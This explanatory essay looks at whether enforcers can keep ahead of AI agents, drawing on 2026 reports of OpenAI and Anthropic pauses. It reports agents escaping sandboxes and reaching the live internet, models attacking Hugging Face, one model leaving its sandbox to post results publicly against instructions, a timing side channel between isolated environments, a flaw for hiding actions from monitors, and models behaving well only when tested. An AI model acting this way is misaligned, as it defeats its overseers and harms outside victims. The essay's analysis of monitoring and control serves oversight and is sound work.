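Enforcers can use AI to find weaknesses in their own controls. After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped from their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) and reached the live internet, according to the company's account quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. In one experiment they passed information between isolated environments through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses the agents found. More capable agents will find more weaknesses, so this kind of testing improves as AI does.

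Victims of an attack can use AI too. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

Monitoring also seems to need a manageable amount of computing power. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing power they use. If a developer always budgets that extra fifth, its monitoring will grow with its agents' activity, although more capable agents may need closer monitoring.

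Agents also depend on chips and electricity, and large data centres are hard to hide. Developers still decide what to train, what to reward and when to stop. They can also have many agents monitor one another, so an agent planning a violation would have to deceive or win over every agent monitoring it.

### Why it might fall behind

Monitors are much less useful together if they share flaws. Suppose a monitoring model misses 20% of violations. If a second model also misses 20% but its mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss 4%. If the second model misses 80% of the violations the first one missed, they miss 16%. Exact copies of the first model would not help. An enforcer should therefore choose monitors from different developers and plant violations to measure how often all the monitors miss the same one.

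Public bodies may grow too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. At the example's rate of one doubling every four months, if an agency took 18 months to buy a monitoring system, the power of the agents it was designed to monitor would have doubled four and a half times by the time it arrived.

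Budgets create a similar problem when they grow more slowly than the activity an agency must monitor. Suppose agents use 100 units of computing power and an agency needs 20 to monitor them properly. A year later the agents use 800, so the agency needs 160. If it has only doubled its budget, to 40 units, it can watch just a quarter of their activity. In the factory example, this could cut the probability of detection from 0.4 to 0.1 and the expected penalty from 160 to 40. A levy on developers' computing power would let the agency's income grow with its workload, but developers would have a reason to lobby against it.

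Developers also cannot pause or monitor models whose weights they have published. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. Safeguards that depend on a developer's cooperation may therefore work for only a limited time, which an enforcer could use to prepare the likely victims.

### Licences that switch agents off

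An enforcer that reacts slowly would do better with agents that stop by default. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a signed compute licence, which is a digital permit that names a model, a computing budget and a time period. The chip checks the signature offline and stops running the agent when the budget or the period runs out. Nobody has to detect a violation or collect a fine, and the operator needs a new licence to keep the agent running.

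In the proposal, the people an agent affects decide whether to renew its licence. They put forward amounts of a special currency for or against the agent, and the system adds up each side's support as

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where each *c* is one person's contribution. Five supporters who contribute 4 each produce support of (5 × 2)² = 100. A single objector who contributes 36 produces only 36, even though she has put in more than all five supporters together. The formula favours the side with more people over the side with more money.

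An agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, say 50 to start and 20 to continue. The agent above leads by 64, so it can start. If a second objector contributes 9 in the next period, the opposition rises to (6 + 3)² = 81 and the margin falls to 19, so the agent stops. More support can give an agent more computing power, but only up to a safety ceiling that outside evaluators set and voters cannot raise.

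The formula makes it essential to know who is voting. If the first objector split her 36 among nine false identities, it would count as (9 × 2)² = 324, and she could stop the agent alone. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system prevents this. They regard the agent manipulating voters as the main unsolved problem. An agent that people talk to every day has many chances to win their support, and it could behave well only while its licence was under review.

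Chandra and colleagues accept that a company might refuse to take part, and expect the full scheme to work only where a law requires it or where an agent's users also own it. To encourage companies to join, they would limit a company's liability to a deposit as long as its agent stayed within its licence. They also suggest that several representatives might have to sign licences together, or that a regulator or an escrow agent might hold the signing key, because whoever holds the key could defeat the scheme by issuing licences improperly. An operator could also run the agent on chips that do not check for a licence.

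The scheme suits agents with a clear community of users and reversible effects, such as an agent that allocates power on a city's grid. Chandra and colleagues exclude weapons, general-purpose chatbots and anything that could cause a catastrophe, which are the agents that worry people most. Permits that expire could still be useful for these agents, with a safety regulator deciding on renewal instead of a vote.

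### Controlling the chips

Licences work only if the chips enforce them. Engineers have built prototypes of hardware that can cap how much computing a chip does and provide evidence of which model it ran. Such hardware can measure use but cannot detect whether the result was harmful, so inspectors still have to assess that.

Export controls limit who can buy advanced chips. Amodei wants to keep them and to restrict China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A chipmaker may oppose controls that cost it sales, and a country that cannot buy chips has a stronger reason to make its own. Smugglers can undermine the controls, and so can companies that rent computing power to unidentified customers. Chips already in use may also lack the new hardware.

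Controls on chips also do little to slow progress that comes from better methods. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power. If AI-assisted research lets a developer get twice as much capability from the same chips, this year's cap on chips will permit much more capable agents next year. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap or set limits on what models can do. Amodei prefers limits on capability, but he has not proposed specific thresholds.

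### Waiting and testing before release

Staged deployment means first releasing a new model to a few users or for a few tasks, then extending access if nothing goes wrong. A company can also stage its own use of a model. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

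The right length for the wait depends on how long flaws take to appear. Suppose half of a model's serious flaws are found within 30 days, half of the remainder in the next 30, and so on. A 14-day wait would reveal about 28% of them, and a 90-day wait about 88%. Either wait is useful only if people are testing the model during it.

A developer could evade the wait by describing its work as safety research, which is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt and which is forbidden. Competitors could also ignore a voluntary wait. If a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot go back to an earlier stage.

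A different weakness of evaluation before release is that a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in December, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), and added that fixed tests cover only the dangers their designers already know about. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, since OpenAI found that models that reasoned more about how they would be judged followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. The company combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for misconduct. Those agents can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

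A developer can also weaken an evaluation by withholding information. Under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and a regulator could block a model's training, internal use or release. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports the idea but doubts that the tests will have consequences. He also reports that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

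METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, answered that publishing it would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable concern, but a regulator with a duty of confidentiality could have seen the evidence without giving it to competitors.

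### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily slowed down in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later restored a more restricted version, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, for two weeks on models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its models and safeguards on a smaller scale.

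The September escape led to a second pause, in which OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October, giving the models stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. The same month, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November.

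A model can cause harm even if it is withheld from the public. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was still in development. Exame, citing Axios, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe their newest unreleased models as harder to control than earlier ones.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer and temporarily stopped some tests that gave models internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted to meet "a higher standard of safety" and was not responding to an incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company is moving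 more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

In the growth example, a six-week halt in the agents' progress would let the enforcer keep its five-thirds lead nine weeks longer, because the enforcer would keep growing during the halt. The real delay will achieve less because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. How the company uses the delay matters more than how long it lasts.

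Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining begins. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. A false statement to investors could bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume, so the company bound by the pause can also end it, a defect that OpenAI's pauses shared.

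In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation but considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI that exceeds human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Either approach would need a regulator with enough engineers and computing power to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. The European Commission can already fine developers, but it too must detect a violation first.

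### Signs that the lead is shrinking

An enforcer should first track the delay between a violation and its discovery, and compare it with the time an agent needs to do harm. In an internal test, one OpenAI model was told to post its results only on the company's messaging system. It took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox so that it could post them on a public website, and a weekly review of the logs would have been far too late to stop it.

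It also matters who discovers a violation. In July, Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems, and OpenAI said only several days later that its models were responsible. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If victims were the first to report a growing share of violations, that would suggest monitoring is falling behind. A rise in the number found by the developer is harder to interpret, because either better monitoring or worse behaviour could cause it.

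OpenAI says it improved its shutdown systems before it resumed training. A convincing test would stop a large group of working agents without warning, record how long this took, and count any still running afterwards. Testers should also try to stop copies on other companies' computers, and should repeat the test with each new model.

Other signs are easier to see from outside:

- A regulator's technical staff and computing budget grow more slowly than the developers' use of computing power.
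- Developers spend a falling share of their computing power on monitoring.
- The gap widens between the best model inside a company and the best one that outsiders have tested.
- Outside evaluators cannot confirm repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every such flaw in its production safeguards, but by late October they had not verified this.
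- A developer relaxes a safety threshold shortly before one of its models would have crossed it, and needs nobody else's consent.
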